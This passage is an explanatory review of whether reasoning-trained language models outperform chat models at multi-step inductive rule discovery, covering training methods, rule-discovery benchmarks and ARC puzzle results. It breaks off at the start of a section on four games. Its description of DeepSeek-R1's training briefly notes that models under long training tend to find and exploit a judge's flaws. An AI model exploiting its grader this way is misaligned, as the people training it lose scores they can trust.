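# Do reasoning-trained language models beat conventional chat models at multi-step induction, and why?

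## What are reasoning-trained models, and what is an inductive task?

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding it. Since late 2024, developers have built these models in two forms: chat models, which answer a request directly, and reasoning-trained models, which write out a long line of thought before answering. Reasoning-trained models do far better on competition mathematics and programming, but those problems mostly require applying known rules. Success on them does not guarantee success at multi-step induction, which requires working out an unknown rule from evidence over several steps.

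### How developers make the two kinds of model

Reasoning-trained models and conventional chat models both start from a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage of long documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

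Further training turns the base model into a chat model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model was trained on, defines the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts next tokens, but on pairs of a request and a good response. In preference optimization, it is shown a better and a worse response to the same request, and training shifts it toward the better one. The resulting model, which developers also call an instruction-tuned or "instruct" model, has no separate thinking phase. It can still work through a problem in writing, and often does when a user asks it to think step by step, but that work is part of the answer.

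A reasoning-trained model usually goes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of chat models had long used a second neural network to score attempts by estimating which answer people would prefer. When answers are checkable, a fixed program can do the scoring instead.

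*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first major reasoning-trained model, describes a simple reward. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question. A program checked each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems, or by running the code against test cases for programming problems. Correct attempts earned an accuracy reward, and attempts that put their reasoning between a pair of markers, apart from the answer, earned a format reward of equal weight. The team did not grade the reasoning itself. It also avoided using trained models as judges at this stage, because a model under long training tends to find and exploit a judge's flaws.

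The algorithm then measured each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers that of the text in the wrong ones. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For their larger model, Ettinger and colleagues therefore filled each training batch only with questions whose attempts had earned different rewards.

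DeepSeek applied this recipe directly to a base model to produce R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer although length was not rewarded. Researchers dispute how much of that ability the base model already had. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning that included ordinary writing tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning that used learned judges for helpfulness and harmlessness. Olmo 3's training also went beyond tasks that programs can check. Programs checked its mathematics, code and instruction-following, but another language model graded its general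 conversation.

### From separate models to an effort setting

The shift to reasoning-trained models began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, while the company's chat model GPT-4o scored 12%. It also shows that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published the method and the models.

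A reasoning-trained model generates text for itself, called its thinking, before its visible answer. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024), in *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, gave a Dutch final school examination in mathematics to GPT-4o and to o1-preview, an early release of o1. On the first attempt, o1-preview scored 76 out of 76 points and GPT-4o scored 66. o1-preview generated 53,971 tokens, while GPT-4o generated 16,071. About three quarters of o1-preview's tokens were thinking that the user never saw, and its visible answers were a little shorter than GPT-4o's.

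At that time a user chose between two products, but within months they began to merge. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, an announcement from February 2025, described the new model as "both an ordinary LLM and a reasoning model in one", with a choice between normal answers and longer thinking. By late 2026 the leading developers had made this the norm, through an effort setting that limits how much a model thinks. OpenAI lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts the whole range, according to OpenAI's model guide. With a model like that, comparing a reasoning model with a chat model means comparing two settings of the same model.

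On several of the strongest models, however, thinking can no longer be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests that set effort to "none". According to Anthropic's user help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud documents the same for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers can vary how much these models think but cannot test them without thinking. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off only the thinking that comes before an answer. The model still thinks between calls to outside tools, and in a long task most of the thinking may happen there.

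### Induction and deduction

Induction is inferring a rule from cases, whereas deduction is applying a known rule to them. For example, starting from 2 and repeatedly applying the rule "double the number and add one" to get 5, 11, 23 and 47 is deduction. Working out the rule from only the sequence 2, 5, 11, 23 is induction, which is open-ended in a way that deduction isn't, because more than one rule will fit. The rule "take the smallest prime number greater than twice the last number" also produces 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47. The two rules first differ at the next term, which is 95 under the doubling rule and 97 under the prime rule.

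Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, built the same contrast into a test for language models. In the deductive version of one task, they named a number base and asked the model to add two numbers in it. In the inductive version, they hid the base and gave worked sums such as 76 + 76 = 174, which is correct in base 8. They also pointed out a flaw in the usual test of induction, which shows a model some examples and asks for the answer to a new case. A wrong answer may mean that the model missed the rule, or that it found the rule but misapplied it.

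To address this, they had the model write the rule as a short program and let a computer run it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both chat models, then got nearly everything right on most of the tasks. The tasks were favorable, since the researchers had picked ones where a single rule fits the examples. Still, errors in applying rules matter in any comparison with reasoning-trained models, because long thinking could raise a score on new cases just by helping the model apply its rule more carefully, without making it better at finding the rule.

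### Fixed examples, self-chosen tests and planning

In some inductive tasks, the solver gets all the examples at the start. The best-known are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of grids of coloured cells, before and after a transformation, and must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

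In a rule-discovery game, the player has to gather the evidence. Most such games derive from the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. In the version for language models in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), the model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes its own triples, learns after each one whether it fits, and then states what it thinks the rule is. A player who starts from 12, −36, −36 and suspects that all three numbers must be even can test a triple that fits that guess, such as 8, 10, 12, or one that breaks it, such as 7, 10, 12. Tasks with fixed examples don't require the skill of choosing between such tests. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses words instead of numbers, and its hidden rules are categories of meaning.

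Planning tasks ask for a series of actions that reaches a goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player knows all the rules from the start, so the task is deductive, and the difficulty is in looking ahead. When the player knows only some of the rules, the task requires induction as well as planning. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are an extreme case because they come with no instructions and no stated goal. A player must try actions to see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win in as few moves as possible.

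Any of these tasks can be multi-step, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. Length alone doesn't make a task multi-step. The Dutch examination had nineteen questions, but de Winter and colleagues gave each to the models separately, so a mistake on one could not affect the next. Sometimes the dependence is within the rule, as in ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to apply several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the first version. In a rule-discovery game, the dependence is between turns, because each yes or no changes which test is worth making next.

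### What a comparison holds fixed

If a reasoning-trained model beats a chat model at one of these tasks, the meaning of the result depends on how similar the two models were. Published comparisons fall into three groups. Even the least closely matched comparisons should use the same harness for both models. The harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it may do and what it remembers between steps.

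| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | Task and, in careful studies, harness | Base model, size, all training, thinking |
| Sibling models (same base model) | Task, harness, size, pretraining | Later training, thinking, length of answers |
| One model, thinking on and off | Task, harness, all training | Thinking, number of tokens, how well training prepared the model for each mode |

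Comparisons of unrelated models are the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that OpenAI's reasoning-trained o3 scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and Meta's chat model Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4%, but those two models differ in many ways besides thinking. Models from the same company can have this problem too. xAI's Grok 3 Mini, with thinking, scored 16.5% and its chat model Grok 3 scored 5.5%, but the two also differ in size.

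Comparing sibling models removes the largest of these differences. Olmo 3 comes as a Think model and an Instruct model built from the same base, and the 32-billion-parameter versions scored 78.1% and 57.9% on AIME 2025 in tests by Ettinger and colleagues. But the Instruct model had also been trained to reason. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) explain in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that both models first went through supervised fine-tuning on examples of long thinking, because this improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without lengthening its answers. Both then went through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on about 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 0.56 billion for Instruct. So the two models behind the 20-point gap differ both in how much reinforcement learning they had and in whether they think before answering.

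On the same contest, switching thinking off in a single model gave a much larger gap, almost 50 points. Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 70.9% with thinking and 21.3% without. The weights were identical, so this is the cleanest test of what thinking does for that model, but it is a worse guide to what a chat model can do. Qwen 3 came within about seven points of Olmo's Think model with thinking on, but fell more than 36 points below Olmo's Instruct model with it off. The Instruct model's training for direct answers probably explains much of that second gap, since it scored only 23.3% before its reinforcement learning.

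## Do reasoning-trained models find hidden rules better when they choose their own tests?

In most published rule-discovery games, reasoning-trained models find more hidden rules than chat models do. This advantage is fairly well supported, with exceptions among small models and in one game about a machine. A common explanation is that reasoning-trained models test their guesses more critically, looking for cases that would prove them wrong. This explanation has weaker support, because when researchers switched thinking on in three models, all three found more rules but did less to refute their own guesses.

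### The 2-4-6 task and the negative test

In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, 29 people tried to find a hidden rule by starting from the triple 2, 4, 6 and testing others of their own. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but 2, 4, 6 suggests something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. A person with that idea who tests 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 gets a yes both times and grows more confident in a wrong rule. According to the summary in *Failing to Falsify*, six of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed about 1.8 triples that broke their current hypothesis for every one that obeyed it, compared with about 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong.

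A positive test is a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is correct, and a negative test is one that should not. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that preferring positive tests is often a sensible strategy, though psychologists had long treated it as an irrational "confirmation bias". *FALSIFYBENCH* restates their argument using two sets, the cases that the hypothesis covers (H) and the cases that the true rule covers (R). A test can refute the hypothesis only if the case is in H but not in R, or in R but not in H.

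If H lies entirely inside R, positive tests can't refute the hypothesis, because everything in H also fits the rule. The player needs a negative test that lands inside R. If R lies entirely inside H, only a positive test can refute the hypothesis, because nothing outside H fits the rule. When H and R overlap partly, or not at all, either kind of test can work.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, as in Wason's task, the player's first hypothesis is probably too narrow. One game opens with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animal". Suppose the player starts with the hypothesis "vertebrate" and proposes salmon, frog and eagle. The answer has to be yes, because all vertebrates are animals. On the second turn the player tries a negative test, proposing octopus, beetle and earthworm. The answer is yes again, which refutes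 "vertebrate". The player then broadens the hypothesis too far, to "living thing", and on the third turn runs a positive test of it with oak, rose and fern. The answer is no, which refutes "living thing". On the fourth turn the player guesses "animal" and wins.

A negative test can also be a waste. If the player had proposed a hammer, a chair and a spoon on the second turn, the answer "no" would not have ruled out "vertebrate". Neither would a "no" to octopus, beetle and oak, because all three items have to fit the rule and the oak doesn't.

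A game played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat shows how this can mislead a player. The hidden rule was "body part" and the opening items were sense organs. On its second turn the model tested retina, cochlea and neuron, predicting that the neuron would fail. The neuron did fail, apparently because a nerve cell did not count as a body part, and the answer seemed to support the narrow hypothesis. Two turns later the model guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". The game gives feedback on guesses as well as tests, so the model was told this was wrong, which helped it find the rule. It then tried heart, kidney and lung, got a yes, and named the rule on turn seven.

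### First results with language models

In 2024, Eryk Banatt and colleagues published WILT, an early version of Wason's task for language models. A model could test up to 30 triples against a hidden rule about three numbers before guessing the rule. *Failing to Falsify* reports that no model found the rule in more than 26% of the 50 games.

A reasoning-trained model first showed a large lead in a looser kind of discovery task. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested four models on Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player combines elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work, so a player needs a sense of which elements might go together. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 discovered 177 elements on average. Human players discovered 42, and the best chat model, GPT-4o, discovered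 35. Meta's two Llama 3.1 models discovered 25 and 9.

o1 repeated itself less than the others did, and it favoured elements that open up many further combinations. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. To explain why chat models neglected this, Pan and colleagues looked inside the larger Llama model. They found that the signal best predicting its choice of element appeared in the first of its layers, while the signal for an element's future usefulness was clearest at layer 72. They concluded that the model settles on a move before it has worked out where the move leads, hence the paper's title. That is a plausible account of one chat model, but nobody could open up o1 to check whether thinking cures the problem. The study also had just one reasoning-trained model, and Little Alchemy 2 is a published game with recipes online, so o1 may have remembered some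 of them. The gap over GPT-4o is still very large.

### The lead in FALSIFYBENCH

*FALSIFYBENCH* is the fullest comparison of the two kinds of model so far, with 12 models that each played the same 100 games. The games were built from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns from narrow categories to broad ones. The hidden rule was one of five broad categories: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. In half of the games, the opening items came from a category close to the rule, such as "bird" for "animal". In the other half, they came from a category more than four levels below it, such as "falcon". A game lasted at most 20 turns. On each turn, the model either proposed three items, stating its current hypothesis and its reasons, or guessed the rule. Reasoning-trained models played at medium effort.

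The best chat model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of its games, and the other chat models in 33% to 35%. The larger reasoning-trained models did better. GPT-5.2-Chat, which the researchers class as a reasoning model despite its name, reached 75%, GPT-OSS-120B 68%, and GLM-5 58%. But two small reasoning-trained models, Qwen3.5-9B at 21% and GPT-5-Nano at 12%, did worse than every chat model, so thinking evidently does not make up for a weak base model. OpenAI has since released several stronger models than GPT-5.2-Chat, so its 75% is a poor guide to the best score possible now.

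The chat models also ran a higher share of positive tests (66% to 82%) than GPT-5-Mini (39%), GPT-5.2-Chat (27%) and GPT-OSS-20B (24%). Across the 12 models, those with a lower share tended to find more rules (a rank correlation of −0.78). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest share, at 82%, and made almost seven guesses per game, so it seems to have relied on wrong guesses to rule out possibilities.

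To put a number on the relation, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

log-odds of success = 1.955 − 4.148 × positive-test share − 0.123 × judging error + a term for each model

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A coefficient of −4.15 means that going from no positive tests to only positive tests would divide those odds by about 63. A more realistic change is a drop in the share of positive tests from 0.75, typical of the chat models, to GPT-5.2-Chat's 0.27, which multiplies the odds by e^(4.148 × 0.48), or about 7. For an average model with no judging error, this raises the predicted chance of winning from 24% to 70%.

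### Does the choice of tests explain the lead?

The researchers call negative testing "the primary driver of success". Their data can't establish that, because they observed how the models tested and did not change it. Five of the 12 models come from OpenAI, all of them reasoning-trained, and every other developer has one, so no chat model can be compared with a reasoning-trained model from the same developer. A low share of positive tests may therefore be just one of many ways in which stronger models differ from weaker ones.

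Comparing a model's games with one another avoids that problem. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost, and nearly every model showed the same pattern. But differences in difficulty between rules could also produce this pattern. "Artifact" was by far the hardest rule. Most models won 30% or fewer of those games, and they ran more positive tests for it than for any other rule. The regression includes no term for the hidden rule, so its estimate of the effect of good testing includes some of the effect of having an easy rule.

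In one "artifact" game that it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat chose good tests but reasoned badly about the results. Nine of its 14 tests were negative. It started from a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and two negative tests quickly showed that the rule wasn't limited to coils or electrical parts. After it wrongly guessed "tangible physical objects", it only had to narrow this to man-made ones. Instead it began to count syllables and letters. It guessed that every word contained an "o", citing chair, car and computer, though chair and car don't. Later it guessed "countable nouns", although cat, dog and bird had already failed to fit the rule.

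This was typical of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost. In 92% of them, it proposed at least one hypothesis about the spelling, sound or form of the words. Its lost games also had many more turns on which the hypothesis only partly overlapped with the rule. GPT-OSS-20B's results also show that refuting wrong hypotheses isn't enough. It had the highest rate of tests that conclusively refuted a wrong hypothesis, 59%, but was not one of the two top scorers.

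A further difficulty is that each model judged its own games, in separate calls that had no memory of earlier turns, and also labelled its own tests as positive or negative. The quality of judging varied a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a human annotator and 0 is chance, GPT-5.2-Chat scored 0.98, while the chat model Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.34 when judging guesses. A model that judges poorly can give itself false answers during the game. The regression found almost no effect of judging errors, but the annotator had checked only one test and one guess per game. Games with errors only on unchecked turns therefore counted as error-free, which would make the errors look less harmful than they were. GPT-5-Nano judged about as well as GLM-5 but won 12 games to GLM-5's 58, which is some reassurance that differences in judging don't fully explain the differences in wins.

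### Switching thinking on in the same model

*Failing to Falsify* makes a more direct comparison by keeping the model fixed and changing only whether it thinks. It tests three sizes of Qwen3 in a number game close to Wason's. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule and then tests a triple. It isn't told whether its guesses are right, and there is no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers chose starting triples that each fit four rules, and used each rule in turn as the hidden one. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits the rules "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing order". Each model played 80 games.

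A separate model turned each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next triple fit the guess. This is more reliable than using the player's stated aim, and it agreed with a human check in 197 of 200 cases. The shares below are calculated from the paper's reported ratio of negative to positive tests.

| Model | Rules found, thinking off → on | Found only after testing, off → on | Positive-test share, off → on |
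|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 5% → 13% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 5% → 21% | 58% → 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 10% → 26% | 67% → 88% |

With thinking on, all three models found more rules, even though they ran fewer negative tests. The gains were modest, and the largest model won only seven more games out of 80. These totals understate the improvement, because models without thinking often won by guessing the rule from the first triple, which is how GPT-4o got all of its wins in this game. If only rules found after at least one test count, thinking more than doubled the success rate at every size. So the thinking models learned more from their tests, although fewer of those were negative tests, which are supposed to be more informative.

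Thinking did not always help in the second game in *Failing to Falsify*. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs any, all or exactly one of them. Thinking raised success from 11% to 32% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 50% for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 64% to 57% for Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, solved 78%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1, solved only 41%, although it had beaten the chat model 35% to 21% in the number game. Jin and colleagues, whom *FALSIFYBENCH* cites, also found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes induction worse.

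In both pairs where the thinking model scored lower, it had run more positive tests. However, Qwen3-14B also ran more positive tests with thinking, and its score doubled.

### Telling a model to seek refutation

A prompt might make models test more critically, even if thinking alone does not. *Failing to Falsify* tries two methods that psychologists developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the prompt tells the player to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is its opposite in that respect. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. A triple that breaks the DAX rule then counts as an example of MED instead of a failure.

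Both methods helped the thinking models, raising average success across six of them from 42% to about 56%. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 41% to 61%, and the share of its tests that were positive fell from 88% to 65%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, already the best at 73%, rose to 78%. Models without thinking gained about six percentage points from Think-in-Opposites and lost six from Dual-Goal, and neither method reliably changed how they tested. This is likely because they answer in about ten tokens, which leaves little room to act on such advice.

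This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the same models played the same games with and without the advice. But Qwen3-32B also generated more tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites (1,450 versus 1,030), so some of its gain may have come from longer thinking. Qwen3-14B is better evidence that the change in tests helped. With Dual-Goal, its share of positive tests fell from 84% to 71% and it found 58% of the rules instead of 34%, while its thinking stayed almost the same length. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, is evidence against that explanation. Think-in-Opposites raised its success from 50% to 59%, even though its share of negative tests hardly changed and its thinking got shorter.

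The researchers then trained models to keep this habit without the prompt. They recorded Qwen3 models playing with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, kept only the turns on which the models chose a test, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on those turns, including the thinking. The trained models then played without the prompt, on rules that were not in the training games. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own recorded turns, rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35%, a gain just short of statistical significance.

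Another pair of training runs helps separate the effect of seeking refutations from that of general skill. Qwen3-8B reached 44% after training on the larger model's ordinary play, though its share of negative tests barely changed. It reached 59% after training on the larger model's play under Think-in-Opposites. So about 22 points of the gain came from training on a stronger model's play, and another 15 from using play in which that model sought refutations.

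Trying to refute its own guesses therefore helps a thinking model, at least in games whose rules are mostly broader than the first guess. But it doesn't follow that this is why thinking models beat chat models, because in the number game the Qwen3 models did better with thinking even though they tested less critically. Both results make sense if thinking mainly improves other parts of the task, such as coming up with plausible rules and checking them against all the answers so far.

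One small experiment supports this reading. The researchers gave the three thinking Qwen3 models a list of 12 rules that included the hidden one, so the models no longer had to invent rules themselves. With only four tests and five guesses, they now found 69% to 79% of the hidden rules. This overstates their ability, because five random guesses from the list would succeed 42% of the time. Think-in-Opposites now added little. It roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests in the two larger models, but one gained only two points and the other gained nothing. Choosing tests more critically seems to matter much less when the right answer is already on the list.

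### Do the models adapt their tests to the answers?

Besides running more negative tests, a good player should change plans as answers come in. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*. Their benchmark, ORACLE, contains 96 hidden systems, including logic circuits, ciphers, moving bodies and opponents in simple games. In most tasks, a model may try 10 or 20 inputs of its choice and must then predict what the system does with new ones.

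Reasoning-trained models did better than chat models here too, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better with thinking than without. OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six kinds of task when models had ten tries, averaging above 70% on most easy systems and around 40% on most hard ones. To save money, the researchers included only models that passed an easier test, so the ranking leaves out the weakest ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among those that failed. Of the 19 that passed, 13 ran with thinking.

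Yin and colleagues tested whether models used earlier results to choose later inputs. They made Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini choose all ten inputs for the circuits and ciphers before seeing any results. The models scored almost the same as when they saw each result immediately. This suggests that they were following a fixed plan, in which case their advantage over chat models can't have come from clever follow-up tests.

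For circuits, though, a fixed plan may be nearly the best one. In the example that the researchers criticise, o4-mini first set all eight inputs to 0 and then switched them on one at a time. In their mathematical appendix, the researchers themselves recommend the same inputs, followed by a few combinations if the circuit is deep. The cipher example is stronger evidence of poorly chosen tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent its first four tries on single letters, but the zigzag cipher it faced rearranges the letters of a message, so a one-letter message reveals nothing. It then tried short words and got none of the final questions right.

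Newer models still have trouble judging how useful a piece of evidence is. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 474 small games in which a model asks questions about something hidden and then submits an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.4 solved 49%, but the paper doesn't report effort settings or compare models with and without thinking, so it can't show how much thinking contributes. Its most relevant experiment gave models all the evidence in a game and asked which observations they could do without. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of them, and its success rate fell from 71% to 49%, so it had often discarded something it needed. A model that misjudges evidence it already has will probably also misjudge which test to run next.

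Fan and colleagues also found that models were usually better at deduction than at induction. GPT-5.4 solved 81% of the deductive games about sequences and 41% of the inductive ones. But in games about sets, three of the four models compared did better at induction.

### When to stop testing

Finding the rule helps little if the model doesn't realise it has found it, and *FALSIFYBENCH* reports strong models that reached the right hypothesis and then dropped it or ran out of turns. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a benchmark that measures this directly. It uses Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players work out a secret rule about which cards may follow one another. The rules range from "only red cards" to "rank must go up after a red card and down after a black one". On each turn the model plays a card from its hand of 12, learns whether the rule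 allows it, states its best guess and its confidence, and decides whether to commit to that guess. The maximum score is 30, and the model loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess it commits to. The number game had no penalty for guesses, but in this benchmark, as in ARC-AGI-3, efficiency affects the score.

Nearly all of the benchmark's 15 entries are reasoning-trained models with thinking on, so it compares such models with one another rather than with chat models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 17.3 points per round, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of its rounds, the most of any model, but came only fifth. It made about one wrong guess every eight rounds, and once it had the right rule, it waited 4.6 turns on average before committing to it. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 committed too early and lost many points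 to wrong guesses.

A player whose confidence is accurate should guess once its chance of being right, p, is above two thirds. Guessing now instead of a turn later saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p, so it raises the expected score when p is greater than 2(1 − p). The models were much too confident to rely on this threshold. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Most of them partly made up for it by waiting until they reported 80% or 90%. The two GPT-5.2 models were the best calibrated and would have gained from guessing sooner.

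Some models also made their rules too complicated. In one game the true rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had found this, but it added conditions about suits and about how often each rank could appear. One condition, that each rank could appear only twice, was already false because three nines had been accepted. More positive or negative tests are not the obvious remedy, because the model already had the correct rule inside a longer one. The benchmark's text doesn't establish how the models chose their cards, since Hugging Face analysed their guesses and not their experiments.

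More thinking did not reliably raise scores. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.7, two of the better models, used a lot of tokens, but DeepSeek R1 used far more than GPT-OSS-120B for a similar result. The clearest comparison is between two effort settings of Gemini 3 Flash. At low effort it used 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn and scored about 13. At high effort it used more than 15,000 per turn after the first few turns and scored 14. This small gain may understate how much better it became at finding rules, because it also committed to guesses more readily. At a reported confidence of 90%, it committed about a third of the time at low effort and more than 60% of the time at high effort.

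## Do they infer rules better from a fixed set of examples?

When a test supplies all the examples at the start, a model can't gain an advantage by choosing better experiments. Reasoning-trained models still lead by a wide margin on grid puzzles and string-rewriting problems of this kind. In a study of four games, however, chat models were better at working out hidden rules. The evidence for reasoning-trained models is stronger, because that study mostly compared small reasoning-trained models with larger chat models, and some of its examples fit more than one rule. But in one of its comparisons OpenAI's o3 lost to GPT-4o, and model size probably doesn't explain that result.

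### The ARC grid puzzles

A simple ARC puzzle might show three pairs of grids. Each input grid has a few blue shapes on a black background, and its output grid is the same except that the largest shape is red. The solver has to notice that size determines the colour, rather than position or outline, and then recolour the right shape in a fourth grid. An answer counts only if every cell is correct. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles rely only on basic knowledge that children typically acquire before age four, and a public set of training puzzles introduces all of it.

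Chat models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, wrote that scores had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Reasoning-trained models then did much better, according to figures ARC Prize published in January 2025.

| System | Tokens per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 11,000 | 14% |
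| DeepSeek R1 | 6,000 | 15.8% |
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3 preview, low | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, high | 57 million | 87.5% |

The three o1 rows are the most informative, because they come from one model. Tripling its tokens raised its score by 14.5 points, and most of that gain came between low and medium effort. R1-Zero did almost as well as R1, so R1's extra training stages shortened its thinking but otherwise made little difference here. The table leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as R1, so it doesn't compare reasoning and chat models that share a base.

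The o3 preview is less typical. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, and it was a different model from the o3 released in April 2025, which scored 60.8%. Researchers have raised chat models' scores above 5% by having them write many candidate programs for each puzzle.

Grok 3 Mini, the smaller model, scored 16.5% with thinking, three times Grok 3's 5.5%. Both cost ARC Prize about one cent per puzzle, so the comparison seems to favor thinking more when cost is considered. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, Grok 3 scored 0% and Grok 3 Mini scored 0.4%. The best result on that test in June 2025 was 8.6%, by Claude Opus 4 with thinking, and ARC Prize called the test "completely unsolved".

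Less than a year and a half later, the strongest models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 also reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models from the strongest. Reflection's Beam 1.0, from October, scored 74% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

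These scores show that models with thinking can solve such puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how much the thinking contributes. GPT-6.2 can't run without thinking, and when scores are close to the maximum, even large changes in effort barely affect them. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), high and max effort both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while on ARC-AGI-2 high effort scored 88.3% and max effort 90.4%. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, max effort solved several that high effort missed, but high effort also solved three that max effort missed, so some of the difference between the two settings is probably luck.

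### Four games in which chat models did better

The main evidence on the other side comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack, and asked them to work out the rules. Each transcript mixed simple or familiar rules with invented "special rules". In the chess transcripts, four of the eight kinds of piece followed special rules. One of these pieces could move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. In poker, one special rule made five cards of alternating colour count as a straight.

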